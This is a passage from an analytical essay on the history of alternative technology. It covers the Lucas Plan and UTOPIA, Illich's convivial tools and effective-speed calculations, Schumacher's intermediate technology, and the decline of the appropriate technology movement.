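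When the company announced 1,100 redundancies in February 1977, workers again banned overtime and stopped some parts from moving between sites. Elliott reports that no redundancies had followed by November, whereas Thorne reports that about 100 of 2,000 threatened jobs were lost. Both accounts suggest that the workers prevented most of the cuts for a time, which was one of the plan's two stated aims.

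The other aim, to make socially useful products, got no further than prototypes. Burnley built two heat pumps, which engineers tested in council houses in Milton Keynes, and the road-rail vehicle made its first test run in 1980. Stewards at the arms manufacturer Vickers and at Chrysler's British factories, among others, took up the idea of alternative products. Vickers' management resisted much as Lucas's had.

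After the Conservatives won the 1979 election, the company no longer had to worry about pressure from Labour ministers. In 1981 it dismissed Mike Cooley, a design engineer and leading figure in the Combine, for spending too much time on union duties. The Combine began to break up in 1982.

The plan also had weaknesses, though some supporters attribute its failure entirely to these opponents. In a 1982 review that McLoughlin discusses, Grahame Thompson argued that the stewards had proposed too many products and had shown that they were technically feasible but not that they would be profitable. Several of the ideas later did well. Wind turbines and hybrid cars became large industries, and in 2022 the French state railway announced trials of an electric road-rail shuttle. This suggests that the engineers had good judgement about technology, though it does not show that Lucas could have made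 money from the same ideas in 1976.

Some employees also had less say in the plan than others. Women at Lucas worked mostly in the offices and rarely came to Combine meetings. Jim Brown, a training officer at the Bradford site, told Thorne that the plan went over the heads of most people below the senior grades. Workers there wound tiny electric motors without knowing what they were for. When Brown showed them a film from the American arms company Lockheed, they learned that their parts went into cruise missiles and, he recalled, were disgusted. These workers had even less control over production than the engineers, and they could contribute less to a plan that depended on technical expertise.

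### A public workshop and a union laboratory

After his dismissal, Cooley went to work for the Greater London Council, the city's government, which Labour had won in 1981. One in eight workers in London was unemployed and manufacturing was declining steeply. The council created an enterprise board to promote jobs, industrial democracy and socially useful production. Between 1983 and 1986 it supported Technology Networks, community workshops where local people could develop prototypes with help from the city's polytechnics.

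The Networks had a public authority paying for their work, which the Lucas stewards had never obtained, but they had no factory. Lucas could have made thousands of the heat pumps its engineers designed, whereas someone with a good prototype from a London workshop still needed a manufacturer. *Technology Networks for Socially Useful Production* (Smith, 2014) finds tensions among the participants over the workshops' social purpose, their place in the economy, and whose knowledge should count. The Networks lost their sponsor in 1986, when Margaret Thatcher's government abolished the council.

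Scandinavian unions had more secure support. Stewart-Halevy recounts in *News from Nowhere* that, from 1970, researchers and off-duty workers studied the effects of automation in four Norwegian and Swedish metal factories. The unions learned from such studies during the 1970s that they often entered negotiations too late. Once an employer had bought a system, its design determined much of how people would work and left little to bargain over. This is Winner's reverse adaptation in a single workplace. The unions concluded that they should help design the technology themselves.

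Graphic workers and computer scientists tried this together in UTOPIA, a project that ran from 1981 to 1986, when newspapers were replacing manual typesetting and page layout with computers. In a Stockholm laboratory, which Lundin (2005) describes in *Designing Democracy*, they used mock-ups of equipment to work out how the new jobs could draw on the skills printers already had. About fifteen people took part, backed by unions representing some 120,000 workers in five countries. Much of the money came from the Swedish Centre for Working Life, a research institute financed by a tax on employers' wage bills.

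In 1983 the project published specifications of what workers should require from new equipment, and unions used them in negotiations with employers. This gave printers a practical way to influence a technology while employers were still choosing it. By 1990, according to an observer whom Lundin cites, Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupations considerably better than those in English-speaking countries. The project probably deserves only part of the credit, because Swedish unions were powerful and a 1976 law had given employees a right to take part in company decisions.

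UTOPIA also had some of the same limits as the Lucas plan. A Stanford University course page criticises it for protecting one skilled craft while ignoring other newspaper workers, who had less power and just as much to lose. Its researchers regarded it as a single demonstration and warned that a lack of co-operation between unions could stop it from going further.

The method spread much more widely than union control. Designers in many countries now practise participatory design, in which a system's future users help to develop it. *NowHere*, a retrospective by the project's leader, Ehn, quotes a 1985 editorial that hoped for "Today Scandinavia, tomorrow, perhaps, the rest of the world." The STEPS Centre, a research group in Brighton, says that such practices survived in a form that suits employers rather than workers. *Co-operative Design*, Sjögren and Sundblad's review of twenty years'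 experience, more charitably attributes lapses in practice mostly to lack of time and insight. The two explanations are compatible, since managers usually set the deadlines. Nurses who test a new records system for their employer may help to improve it, but they do not gain the right to refuse it.

### Has the world of the craftsman vanished?

Winner objected that the world which gave craft production its meaning no longer exists. A village potter made things for neighbours, using materials and customs that everyone there understood. Someone who takes up pottery today, when dishes come from factories, has a satisfying hobby but no comparable place in the economy. Mumford's suggestion that people use their leisure for skilled work is open to this objection, because it leaves the rest of their week unchanged.

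The trials are a good answer to one version of the objection, that workers who direct production would have to return to hand tools. Nobody at Lucas wanted that. The stewards proposed remote handling, hybrid engines and computer-controlled machines, and the Stockholm printers helped to design software. Mumford's definition allows for this, since it depends on who directs the work, not on how old the tools are. People can evidently use advanced engineering while having much more say over it than most employees do.

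But the village potter also had an independence that the trials did not recover. Potters could change the shape of a pot without a board's approval, and Mumford's farmers could feed themselves while the king's officials came and went. The Lucas engineers needed the company's factories, its wages and, for many of their products, a government willing to buy. Their skills had developed around defence contracts, and they could not take those skills elsewhere as a group. When Lucas refused, they could delay redundancies by disrupting its existing business, but they could not put a heat pump into production without the company.

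## Is there a point beyond which a tool defeats its own purpose?

The Lucas stewards thought a large factory could serve the public well if its workers helped choose its products. Illich thought this was true of only some tools. *Tools for Conviviality* (Illich, 1973) names multilane highway networks, strip mines and compulsory school systems as tools that do damage whoever owns them, even a workers' commune. Illich believed such tools had grown past the point at which they stopped serving their purpose, and he wanted each society to find these points and keep its tools below them.

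By "tool" Ivan Illich meant almost anything that people design as a means to an end, including drills, power stations, school curricula and marriage laws. His subject is nearly as broad as Ellul's technique, but his claim is easier to test than Ellul's because it implies that some result gets worse as the tool grows.

### Two watersheds in medicine

Illich's main example was medicine. He wrote that it passed a first watershed around 1913, when a patient with a recognised disease began to have a better than even chance of getting effective treatment from a trained doctor. Many of the advances of that period were simple. Clean water reduced infant deaths from diarrhoea, quinine controlled malaria, and diabetics could inject themselves with insulin. Doctors could measure these benefits, and ordinary people could learn to use many of the new methods.

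Illich dated medicine's second watershed to about 1955. By then, he argued, doctors were creating new kinds of illness, such as drug-resistant infections, and spending heavily to prolong the lives of very sick people. They had also taken over the care of pregnant, ill and dying people from relatives, so demand for professional care rose faster than hospitals could meet it. Each further addition to medicine brought less benefit and eventually did more harm than good.

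Illich thought that schools, transport and other large institutions had followed the same course, first frustrating their own purposes and then becoming threats to society. This is his idea of counterproductivity.

Illich said his argument did not depend on the exact dates, but the second watershed is hard to find at any date. He defined it by the physical well-being of the largest number of people. Life expectancy in the United States was about 70 years in 1955 and is now more than 78. Medicine accounts for only part of that gain, since people also smoke less, and Illich rightly attributed much of the earlier gains to sanitation and farming. Even so, if medicine had been doing more harm than good since 1955, something else would have had to improve health enormously to offset the harm.

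Illich also counted loneliness, prolonged suffering and social control among the harms of medicine, and said that no quantitative standard could add them up. He may have been right, but if so, nobody can show that their total exceeds the benefits.

His argument works better for particular treatments. Doctors who prescribe antibiotics too freely breed bacteria that the drugs no longer kill. Researchers can measure this resistance, so they can show that overuse partly defeats the drugs' purpose without deciding whether medicine as a whole does more harm than good.

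### Convivial tools and radical monopoly

Illich's alternative was a society with enough convivial tools. He called a tool convivial to the extent that anybody can easily use it, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose they have chosen. One person's use does not prevent another's, users need no certificate, and nobody has to use the tool just because it exists.

Illich's definition of a convivial tool does not depend on how advanced the tool is. Most hand tools qualify, and so does the telephone, because anyone with a coin can call whomever they like and no official decides what they talk about. Illich also included the postal service and the typical Mexican market. He accepted that a convivial society would have some trains, power stations and even television. He cared about the balance between tools that help people pursue their own aims and tools that create the demands they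 satisfy.

The telephone also shows how a tool can lose this quality without any change in how it works. Once most people have one, employers and relatives expect everyone to be reachable, and a person without a phone misses things. The telephone then fails Illich's last condition, that a tool should oblige nobody to use it. That pressure is one reason many Amish districts keep the telephone out of the house.

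At its extreme, this obligation becomes what he called a radical monopoly. If Coca-Cola were the only soft drink on sale in a country, it would have an ordinary monopoly, but a thirsty person could still drink water. A radical monopoly exists when one *type* of product becomes the only practical way to meet a need. In Los Angeles, cars had made it nearly impossible to get around on foot or by bicycle, and this would have been true whichever company sold the most cars.

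Illich had watched something similar happen in Mexico, where he lived. In the 1930s the government connected villages by dirt roads, and slow, tough trucks with wooden benches carried people and their goods together. A farmer could ride to market with his pig. After 1945 the government spent the money on highways between the main cities, and specialised lorries replaced the old trucks in most areas. The farmer now had to sell the pig to a meat merchant's driver and take a bus to town, and his taxes helped pay for the highways. Illich cites two large states where less than 1 per cent of the population travelled more than fifteen miles in any one hour during 1970.

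Illich saw the same process in housing. In Massachusetts, owners built or took full responsibility for building 32 per cent of one-family homes in 1945, but only 11 per cent in 1970, even though materials and tools for amateur builders had improved. He blamed building codes, unions, mortgage rules and the market. The decline could mean that people lost the ability to build, but it could also mean that they preferred not to, since some families probably grew richer and were glad to pay a builder.

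### Who would set the limits?

Illich wanted the people affected by a tool, not experts, to decide how large or fast it should be. Researchers could find the range in which a tool begins to crowd out people's own abilities, but only those affected could say how much of this they would tolerate. He expected them to reach a series of temporary agreements on particular limits and to keep adjusting them.

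He placed unusual hope in the courts. Under English and American common law, a citizen and a corporation are formally equal, the citizen has to prove only a specific grievance, and the ruling guides later cases. He pointed out that most constitutions don't prevent a legislature from setting upper limits on productivity or professional privilege. He admitted that judges and legislators favoured growth, and that most plaintiffs were asking for a larger share of its products. A lawyer who defended a limit would probably lose, but could use the trial to argue for it in public.

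A more basic difficulty is that, by Illich's own account, the people who inflict the harm are also the people who suffer it. A lawsuit needs a defendant, and a Houston resident who can no longer walk to the shops would have to sue all the motorists, probably including herself. Illich also saw that voters might not help, because many more people are against cars than are against driving them.

### Sixteen hundred hours for a car

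Illich's best-known number is his estimate of a car's real speed in *Energy and Equity* (1973), which began as an article for *Le Monde*. He estimated that the typical American man devoted more than 1,600 hours a year to his car, including time spent driving, sitting in traffic, parking, and working to pay for the car, petrol, insurance, tolls, taxes and fines. In those hours the man travelled 7,500 miles, an average of about 4.7 miles per hour, which is roughly the speed of a fast walk.

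Illich gave no breakdown of the 1,600 hours, and the total looks too high. At an average of 25 miles per hour, driving 7,500 miles takes 300 hours. If parking and other chores took another 100, the remaining 1,200 hours would all have to be paid work to cover the car's costs, well over half of a 2,000-hour working year. Few Americans can have spent that much of their pay on a car.

The method is still useful, and it works for any vehicle. Let *s* be the average speed from door to door, *k* the cost per mile, and *w* the traveller's hourly wage after tax. A journey of *d* miles takes *d/s* hours. It costs *d × k*, which takes *d × k/w* hours to earn. The effective speed *E* is the distance divided by the sum of these two times. The distance cancels out, which leaves:

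1/*E* = 1/*s* + *k*/*w*

Héran's *About the effective speed of transport modes* sets out this formula and explores what follows from it. As an invented but plausible example, suppose a car averages 25 miles per hour and costs 60 cents a mile, while a bicycle averages 12 miles per hour and costs 10 cents a mile.

| Hourly wage after tax | Effective speed by car | Effective speed by bicycle |
|---|---|---|
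| 10 dollars | 10.0 mph | 10.7 mph |
| 40 dollars | 18.2 mph | 11.7 mph |

If the hours worked to pay for a car count as travel time, a low-paid driver is slower than a cyclist, while a well-paid driver in the same car on the same road is much faster. The car and the bicycle are equally fast at a wage of about 11.50 dollars. This is a kind of threshold, but it is one of income rather than speed, and it changes with the price of petrol, the traffic and the cost of the car.

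The formula also limits the effective speed to *w/k*, however fast the car goes, because the driver still has to earn the money for the trip. The limit is just under 17 miles per hour for the low-paid driver and about 67 for the well-paid one.

But if the cost per mile stays the same, driving faster always raises the effective speed, though by less and less as it approaches the ceiling. Illich held that traffic began to take up more of people's time, and to divide them more sharply, once some vehicle exceeded 15 miles per hour. His calculation doesn't produce that number or any other universal limit.

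A limit appears only if the cost per mile rises with speed, as it does when faster traffic uses more fuel and causes more noise and worse accidents. Héran suggests adding these costs to *k*. In the simplest case, the cost per mile is a constant *b* multiplied by the speed, and the best speed is the square root of *w/b*. Going faster than that wastes time. The optimum rises with the wage, so it would be higher in a richer society than in a poorer one. Héran thinks that nobody yet knows enough about how the harms vary with speed to calculate the optimum for a city. For French roads between cities, excluding motorways, he cites an estimate of 84 kilometres per hour, which is close to the legal limit of the time and far above a bicycle's speed.

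### What later calculations found

Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French engineer and philosopher who worked with Illich, made the first detailed calculations, using French data for 1967. Héran reproduces his results, in kilometres per hour:

| | Bicycle | Citroën 2CV (economy) | Simca 1301 (average) | Citroën DS21 (luxury) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior executive, Paris | 14 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Employee, middle-sized town | 13 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
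| Skilled worker, middle-sized town | 13 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Farm worker, rural area | 12 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The bicycle matches or beats every car, and its advantage ranges from none for an executive in a cheap car to threefold for a farm worker in an expensive one.

Wages have since risen much faster than the cost of driving. Héran estimates that between 1967 and 2012 real hourly wages in France grew by 150 per cent, while average car speeds and the cost per kilometre each rose by about 30 per cent. By his figures, a car's effective speed rose from 14.4 to 22.6 kilometres per hour, and a bicycle's only from 12.2 to 13. He concludes that cars are now slower than bicycles only in cities. He also writes that the car was slower than the bicycle in 1967, but by his own averages it was slightly faster.

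Paul Tranter, an Australian researcher, found more mixed results in *Effective Speeds*, a 2004 report for the Australian Greenhouse Office. For someone on average full-time earnings who travelled 15,000 kilometres a year, the effective speed was 23.1 kilometres per hour in a small Hyundai, 21.3 by bus, and 12.8 in a large luxury off-road vehicle. An average family car and a bicycle were equal at 18.1. The owner of the family car spent 333 hours a year in it and 444 hours earning the money to pay for it. The comparison favours the bicycle a little, since hardly anyone would ride 15,000 kilometres a year.

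Tranter later compared cities and found that effective car speeds ranged from 18.3 kilometres per hour in Canberra to 3 in Nairobi, where wages are far lower, according to the European Cyclists' Federation's *Cycling Because It's Faster*. World Carfree Network's *Time Pollution* reports an estimate that a small car is 3 kilometres per hour faster than a bicycle when only the owner's costs are counted, but 1 kilometre per hour slower when the costs to others from pollution, accidents and road building are included.

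All of these results depend on treating an hour at work as equal to an hour on the road. Dupuy himself doubted this. Most employees who sell their car cannot simply work an hour less, and work brings company and a place in society that sitting in traffic does not. Héran fairly replies that transport planners make much the same assumption when they convert travel time into money, but that does not make the assumption true.

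Effective speed also counts every mile as a benefit, which is a more serious problem for both sides. Illich's main complaint was that cars create the distances they help people to cross. A family that drives ten miles to a supermarket has a higher effective speed than one that walks half a mile to a grocer, but it may not eat any better. Héran reports that people have tended to spend about an hour a day travelling, however fast they can go, and to make about the same number of trips. Faster transport therefore mostly lets them travel further. This gives them a valuable wider choice of jobs, shops and friends, but does not save them time.

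Illich's calculation also describes only one traveller at a time. It leaves out how the driver's speed affects someone who has no car and whose grocer has closed. The argument about such people mattered most to Illich, and it would hold even if every car were faster than a bicycle.

### Do all tools have a threshold?

Illich wrote that each major class of industrial products has an identifiable range in which the product begins to crowd out what people can do for themselves. He thought this was a general economic law and used traffic only to illustrate it. A weaker claim is that some tools, in some places, serve their purpose less well beyond a certain level of use, and that researchers can measure this.

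The weak claim, that some tools defeat their own purpose beyond a certain point, is true. Antibiotic resistance is one case, and driving in a congested city on a low wage is another. But the evidence has to show that results get worse, not just that they stop improving. The American road studies, for example, show that widening roads does little to relieve congestion, but not that it makes congestion worse.

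The strong claim has clear counterexamples. A sewer system protects a city better when every house is connected. Vaccination works better as more people accept it, because the disease has fewer people to spread through. Illich could answer that universal sewers and vaccines make people dependent on engineers and doctors. They do, but a tool that creates a radical monopoly can still serve its purpose extremely well, and people may reasonably decide that the dependence is worth it.

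A community therefore cannot assume that a limit exists, so it has more work to do than Illich's theory suggested. It has to say what a particular tool is for, measure whether more of it still helps, and separately decide how much dependence it will accept.

### Ownership, scale or work?

Illich had already rejected the simpler socialist explanation that the tools did harm because private owners ran them for profit. He argued that as long as people condemn the Ford Motor Company only for making Ford rich, they will go on believing that the same factory could make the public rich. A highway cuts a neighbourhood in two whether a company or the state collects the tolls. The Soviet Union had abolished private ownership of industry, yet it had built the same kinds of factories and schools as the West.

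The economist Harry Cleaver accepted most of this but thought Illich had picked the wrong cause. He wrote his 1987 notes, *Industrialism or Capitalism?*, as an autonomist Marxist, part of a current that studies workers' own struggles more than parties or governments. He defined capitalism as a system in which some people can make others work endlessly, whoever owns the factory, and by that definition the Soviet Union was capitalist too.

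Cleaver's best evidence is that people can lose control of their lives without large machines. After the American Civil War, landowners kept freed slaves in debt and forced them to work long hours as sharecroppers with simple farm tools. He argued that when employers did bring in large machines, it was often because machines do not strike. Cleaver therefore thought that removing a harmful technology would achieve little if the same people remained in charge, since they would find another.

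Cleaver also accused Illich of inconsistency about the law. Illich believed that a corporation's structure could not serve convivial ends, yet he expected courts and legislatures to serve them without changing form, even though they had also developed to serve industry. Cleaver found no evidence in the book for this exception.

The sharecroppers refute the idea that small tools are enough to make people free. Illich did not quite hold that idea, since he wrote that retooling society would remain "a pious dream" without socialist justice. But he said much less than Cleaver about who would resist and why. At Lucas Aerospace, for example, the managers could have used the factories to make heat pumps but refused, so the factories' size was not the obstacle.

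Illich has the stronger argument about roads, because a fast road would still be hard to cross on foot however much working life changed. Cleaver partly concedes this in one of his examples. He imagines a city that bans cars from the centre and keeps a shared pool of them for trips outside, and says that the car would then be a different social institution. That arrangement is the kind of limit on a tool that Illich wanted a community to choose.

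### Barefoot doctors and home computers

Illich cited China's barefoot doctors as an example of a convivial institution in practice. They were villagers who took short courses and treated their neighbours' common illnesses while continuing their ordinary work. He wondered whether they could resist professional doctors who wanted to make them the lowest rank of a medical hierarchy. They could not do so for long. In the early 1980s the government broke up the communes that had paid them. In 1985 the health ministry dropped the title, and those who passed an examination became certified village doctors. Cleaver also questioned the example, on the grounds that a state unwilling to spend money on rural health had organised the whole scheme from above.

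Lee Felsenstein, an engineer in Berkeley, California, made the most deliberate attempt to build a convivial tool. In August 1973 he and a few others installed a teletype terminal in a record shop, next to a busy noticeboard, and connected it by telephone line to a large computer in San Francisco. The system, which they called Community Memory, let anyone who walked in post messages with keywords and search those left by others. Musicians used it to find bands, and other visitors left poems and jokes.

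This first version closed in early 1975. The terminal needed expert maintenance, and Felsenstein, who had read *Tools for Conviviality*, concluded that a public computer would survive only if its users could repair it. He designed one from separate modules that people could understand, fix and extend, and called it a convivial cybernetic device. This use of the book was unexpected because Illich distrusted computers and feared they would soon decide what was best for the growth of other tools.

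The design never went on sale, but Felsenstein put some of its ideas into the Sol-20, an early personal computer from 1976. He also chaired meetings of the Homebrew Computer Club, where hobbyists exchanged circuit diagrams and programs, and where Steve Wozniak showed the machine that became the first Apple computer. For a few years, the personal computer was close to what Illich had described. Owners could open it, alter it and write their own programs, and nobody else required them to have one.

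This changed as companies sold computers to millions of people who did not want to solder or program. The companies closed the cases and licensed the software. Many smartphones now run only the programs that their maker approves, and banks, employers and government offices increasingly assume that everyone has one. A few enthusiasts built personal computers to free people from large institutions, but people now need such devices to deal with those institutions. Ordinary users still gained a great deal, including cheap ways to write, publish and talk to one another, so the personal computer was not a failure. It gave them the access that its early supporters had promised, but little of the control. Community Memory returned to Berkeley in the 1980s, with terminals in several public places, and closed in the early 1990s.

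Part of the original idea survives in free and open-source software, which users may inspect and change. Professional designers have paid Illich less attention. *Convivial Fabrication* (Batra, Zunder and colleagues, 2026) finds that researchers on human-computer interaction have taken up his idea of conviviality only occasionally, for example in work on farm equipment and music software for blind people, and in one study of AI in marketing. Batra and colleagues interviewed 23 woodworkers, textile artists and metalworkers about digital tools. One of their examples is a laser cutter, which follows the line drawn on a screen regardless of knots in the wood. They recommend tools that let craftspeople respond to the material as they work and that are modular, as Felsenstein's terminal was.

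### Speed limits without Illich

Governments limit speed, but hardly ever for Illich's reasons. In 1974 the United States adopted a national limit of 55 miles per hour to save fuel during the oil crisis, and Congress repealed it in 1995. Spain reduced the limit on most city streets to 30 kilometres per hour in 2021, and Wales made 20 miles per hour its default in built-up areas in 2023, both mainly to prevent deaths and injuries. Illich had asked what consequences Peru's military would face for limiting the whole country to 20 miles per hour, whereas the Welsh limit covers residential streets but not motorways.

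Héran points out that Amsterdam, Copenhagen, Zurich and other cities that calmed their traffic have not declined, which is evidence against one fear about Illich's proposals. These cities also suggest that a limit can win support when people see its benefits on their own street. Parents who want their children to cross the road safely do not need to accept a theory of industrial society. A ceiling on the speed of all transport would have far fewer obvious beneficiaries. In 2023, to reduce carbon emissions, France banned domestic flights on routes where a train takes less than two and a half hours. The ban affected only three routes, and it sent passengers to high-speed trains, which Illich would also have considered much too fast.

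His criteria have had a longer life among advocates of degrowth, who want rich countries to plan for lower production and consumption. In 2018 the German researcher Andrea Vetter published a Matrix of Convivial Technology, based partly on her fieldwork with groups that design their own equipment. It has five criteria:

- relatedness, or what the technology does to relations between people
- accessibility, or who can build and use it
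- adaptability, or how easily people can alter it and combine it with other things
- bio-interaction, or how it affects living things
- appropriateness, or whether it suits the task and the place.

Users apply each criterion at four levels: materials, manufacture, use and infrastructure. This makes twenty separate judgements and prevents some easy mistakes. A bicycle, for instance, does very well in use, since almost anyone can ride and repair one, but less well in manufacture, because its bearings and chain come from specialised factories. A cargo bike with an electric motor also needs a battery whose metals come from mines.

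The matrix gives no total score or cut-off, so it avoids Illich's mistake of expecting a threshold for everything. But two groups can fill it in differently and have no way to settle the disagreement. It works best for people who already share its values and are choosing what to build. It would not give a council deciding on a new road a way to weigh a shorter drive for some residents against a longer walk for others.

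## Why did the appropriate technology movement rise and then collapse?

Illich wanted communities to set upper limits on their tools, while Schumacher, whose best-known book also appeared in 1973, wanted engineers to design better tools for people who had very few. Schumacher based his argument on the cost of creating a job, so he didn't need a theory of thresholds.

Schumacher worked for Britain's National Coal Board from 1950 to 1970. *Between the ‘Hand-Loom’ and the ‘Samson Stripper’* (Leonard, 2022) describes how he helped to mechanise the mines while privately turning against heavy technology. He called this his double life. In 1955 he spent three months in Burma reviewing a development plan by American consultants, and concluded that it would damage a society that was content with less. In 1962 India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, asked him to advise on rural development. According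 to the Schumacher Center for a New Economics, this was when he arrived at the idea of an intermediate technology.

### The price of a job

Schumacher thought that poor people needed work above all, and that modern factories could not supply enough of it. Puerto Rico's development programme was unusually successful, but the factories it sponsored added only about 5,000 jobs a year between 1952 and 1962, while the labour force was likely to grow by about 40,000 a year.

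In *Intermediate Technology*, Schumacher (1973) ranked technologies by the cost of equipping one worker. He called a poor country's traditional tools a £1 technology and a rich country's machinery a £1,000 technology. The figures were symbolic, but he thought the gap was too wide for anyone to cross. In a rich country, equipping one worker costs roughly a year's earnings, so someone who saves a month's pay every year can own a workplace after twelve years. If the equipment costs ten years' earnings, the same saver needs 120 years. The expensive technology therefore cannot spread through ordinary saving, while its products put traditional workshops out of business.

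Schumacher proposed a £100 technology, much more productive than the old tools and much cheaper than the new ones. It would create jobs where people already lived, use fairly simple methods, and rely mainly on local materials to make things for local use.

In a 1971 talk to the India Development Group in London, he applied the argument to India as a whole. He put the country's national income at £15,000 million a year and assumed it could spend 5 per cent of this, £750 million, on equipping new jobs. He thought it needed 50 million new jobs.

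| Cost of equipping one worker | New jobs each year | Time needed for 50 million jobs |
|---|---|---|
| £150 | 5 million | 10 years |
| £1,500 | 500,000 | 100 years |
| £5,000 | 150,000 | 333 years |

Schumacher gave 170,000 jobs for the last row, apparently by mistake. He also assumed that economic growth and population growth would cancel each other out. Neither point changes the conclusion, because the most expensive option is more than thirty times too slow.

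The economist Nicholas Kaldor objected that this counts jobs but not output. He suggested that ten times as much capital per worker might produce twenty times as much output per worker. If so, spending £750 million at £1,500 a job rather than £150 would employ a tenth as many people but produce twice as much. A government could tax the larger output and invest the revenue.

Schumacher replied that no such general law exists, and that the calculation assumes the machines are running. He had seen modern equipment on rural industrial estates stand idle most of the time for lack of materials, transport, finance or customers. This is a good reply because, by Kaldor's own figures, a factory working at half capacity would lose its whole advantage. Schumacher added that unemployed people produce nothing, while people with simple tools can make more tools. If a district needs earth moved, some of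 its unemployed can build wheelbarrows for the others.

The dispute has no general resolution because the ratio of capital to output varies by industry. Schumacher was probably too casual about exports, treating them as an open question that could wait. Several East Asian countries later escaped poverty largely by exporting manufactured goods. But many of their factories began with cheap machines and large numbers of workers, which is closer to Schumacher's advice than to Kaldor's.

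### Egg cartons in Zambia

Schumacher had first set out the idea in a 1965 paper for a United Nations conference in Chile. Development economists mostly took technology as given and asked only how to transfer it, and many ridiculed him. The paper nevertheless led him and a few colleagues to found the Intermediate Technology Development Group in London in 1966. The group collected, revived and designed tools that he liked to describe as "between the sickle and the combine harvester".

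One of his favourite examples came from Zambia, where egg producers wanted cheap cartons made from waste paper. Real Life's *Appropriate Measures* reports that the smallest machine on the market had to make a million cartons a month to cover its costs, while Zambia needed only a million a year. The group designed a much smaller machine at a reasonable price. Zambia had lacked one because manufacturers designed for bigger markets, not because anyone had withheld it.

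By the early 1980s more than 1,000 organisations were following similar principles. The United States Congress set aside up to $20 million over three years for a new body, Appropriate Technology International, to support such work abroad. The World Bank and the OECD, a group of mostly rich industrial countries, also took an interest.

Many people in poor countries suspected they were being offered second-best technology. A Soviet paper at one international conference called appropriate technology a Western trick to stop poor countries from developing. Schumacher answered that this complaint came from people who were not in need themselves, since the very poor had neither the best nor the second best. That was true of many villagers, but it was also a convenient reply for a European adviser, and it didn't show what the villagers wanted.

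### The American movement

Minnesota Public Radio (MPR, 1977) reported in March that *Small is Beautiful* had sold more than 300,000 copies. Schumacher toured the United States for six weeks that year, speaking to packed halls and meeting President Jimmy Carter. He died of a heart attack in September on a Swiss train, on his way to another engagement.

His Indian readers worried about a shortage of jobs, while his American readers worried about a shortage of cheap oil, and many of the Americans opposed nuclear power. Some had read Illich, and others had drifted away from the protest movements of the 1960s. The New Alchemy Institute on Cape Cod, for instance, built "arks", structures meant to supply a family's food, heat and shelter under one roof for no more than the price of a new house.

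Public money followed quickly. In 1976 Governor Jerry Brown created an Office of Appropriate Technology in California, and federal funds helped set up the National Center for Appropriate Technology in Butte, Montana, which looked for ways to save energy in poor households. The Department of Energy ran a programme of small grants, generally no more than $50,000 each. A survey funded by the National Science Foundation listed some 200 American projects and groups. Greene (1978), in *An Introduction to AT*, records this enthusiasm but guesses, from an informal survey, that nine out of ten people had never heard of appropriate technology.

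The idea also became vaguer when it crossed the Atlantic. In a Zambian egg business, anyone could see what a machine had to be appropriate to. Winner pointed out in *The Whale and the Reactor*, his 1986 essay collection, that rich countries had no such standard, because the movement objected to those countries' own needs and habits. Some advocates listed virtues instead. One British list had 35 criteria, including low pollution, craft production and democratic politics, and its compiler insisted that they formed a single system. Winner thought they obviously did not. Wood-burning stoves are small and decentralised, but they had badly polluted the air in some towns, and some of the worst sweatshops in history had used plenty of labour and little capital.

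### Two endings, twenty years apart

Winner dated the end of the American movement to the evening of 4 November 1980, when Ronald Reagan won the presidency. The new administration preferred to leave energy to the market. In 1981 it closed the antipoverty agency that had funded the centre in Butte. California's office closed when a Republican governor took over in 1983. The Butte centre survived on other contracts and now mostly gives advice on farming and on saving energy in buildings.

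The movement lasted longer abroad. *The Death of Appropriate Technology I* (Polak, 2010) said that it had died "peacefully in its sleep" about ten years earlier. By then donors had lost patience. The German and Dutch exchanges for appropriate technology, GATE and TOOL, had shut down, and Appropriate Technology International had lost its congressional funding and changed its name. Schumacher's own group survived and became Practical Action.

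The two endings came too far apart for any single event to explain both. Reagan's victory explains the closures in California and Washington much better than it explains the one in the Netherlands.

### Was it politics and culture?

The historian Carroll Pursell, whose 1993 history of the American movement is widely cited, blamed its collapse on politics and culture. According to *Semantron 25 Summer 2025* (2025), part of his argument was that the government kept subsidising large-scale industry. New offices and small grants did not change this, so household solar heaters had to compete with fuels that had received decades of public support.

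Pursell also argued that many Americans associated the movement with femininity, and that this hurt it once the national mood favoured toughness. Its supporters did speak of "soft" and "gentle" technology. An article in RAIN (1983), one of the movement's magazines, called those values close to feminist ones and blamed a "dominant male power structure" for society's technologies.

The subsidies are well documented, but the cultural argument is harder to test, and some evidence points against it. When Winner visited a fair of alternative products in Boston in May 1978, the people selling solar collectors and wood stoves talked about thrift, sound engineering and good business sense, all respectable conservative virtues. The stove trade was thriving, with at least a dozen makers at that one fair. But almost no political campaigners had a stand at the fair, apart from groups opposing nuclear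 power or trying to save whales.

### Waiting for a better mousetrap

In "Building the Better Mousetrap", Winner bases his own explanation on that absence. The title comes from a saying attributed to Ralph Waldo Emerson, that the world will make a path to the door of anyone who builds a better mousetrap. Winner thought the movement's members similarly believed that if they put up a windmill or a solar house, neighbours would copy it, and that after enough copying the country would no longer need nuclear power stations. So they published manuals and built demonstration models, and gave little thought to the utilities, companies and agencies that would lose from the change.

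Winner's second complaint, which he considered more serious, was that the movement ignored the history of technology. Its members rarely asked when a field had taken a wrong turn, what the alternatives had been, or why people had rejected them.

The speed of the collapse supports Winner's argument, since the movement had no organised body of voters or workers that could make a governor regret closing an office. But his essay also supports a simpler explanation, that few of the devices worked well. He admitted this, and wrote that visitors to the demonstration sites often heard that the windmill was under repair and the solar collector would be running next week. To that extent, the movement never tested the theory Winner accused it of holding, that better devices would displace an entrenched industry.

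### Did anybody ask the price?

Paul Polak, a psychiatrist who founded the development organisation International Development Enterprises, thought tinkerers had run the movement when it needed entrepreneurs. He once sat on a plane next to a young engineer who was designing a tool carrier for African farmers, a frame that could serve as a plough, a cultivator or a cart. Polak asked what it would cost, and the engineer didn't know.

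The tool carrier is good evidence for Polak's view. In 1988 Paul Starkey, a specialist in animal traction, reviewed thirty years of tool carrier projects in his book *Perfected Yet Rejected*. Engineers had produced more than 45 designs and about 10,000 machines, but hardly any farmers kept using them for several purposes. The carriers were expensive, heavy and awkward to convert from one job to another. Farmers preferred separate, simpler implements.

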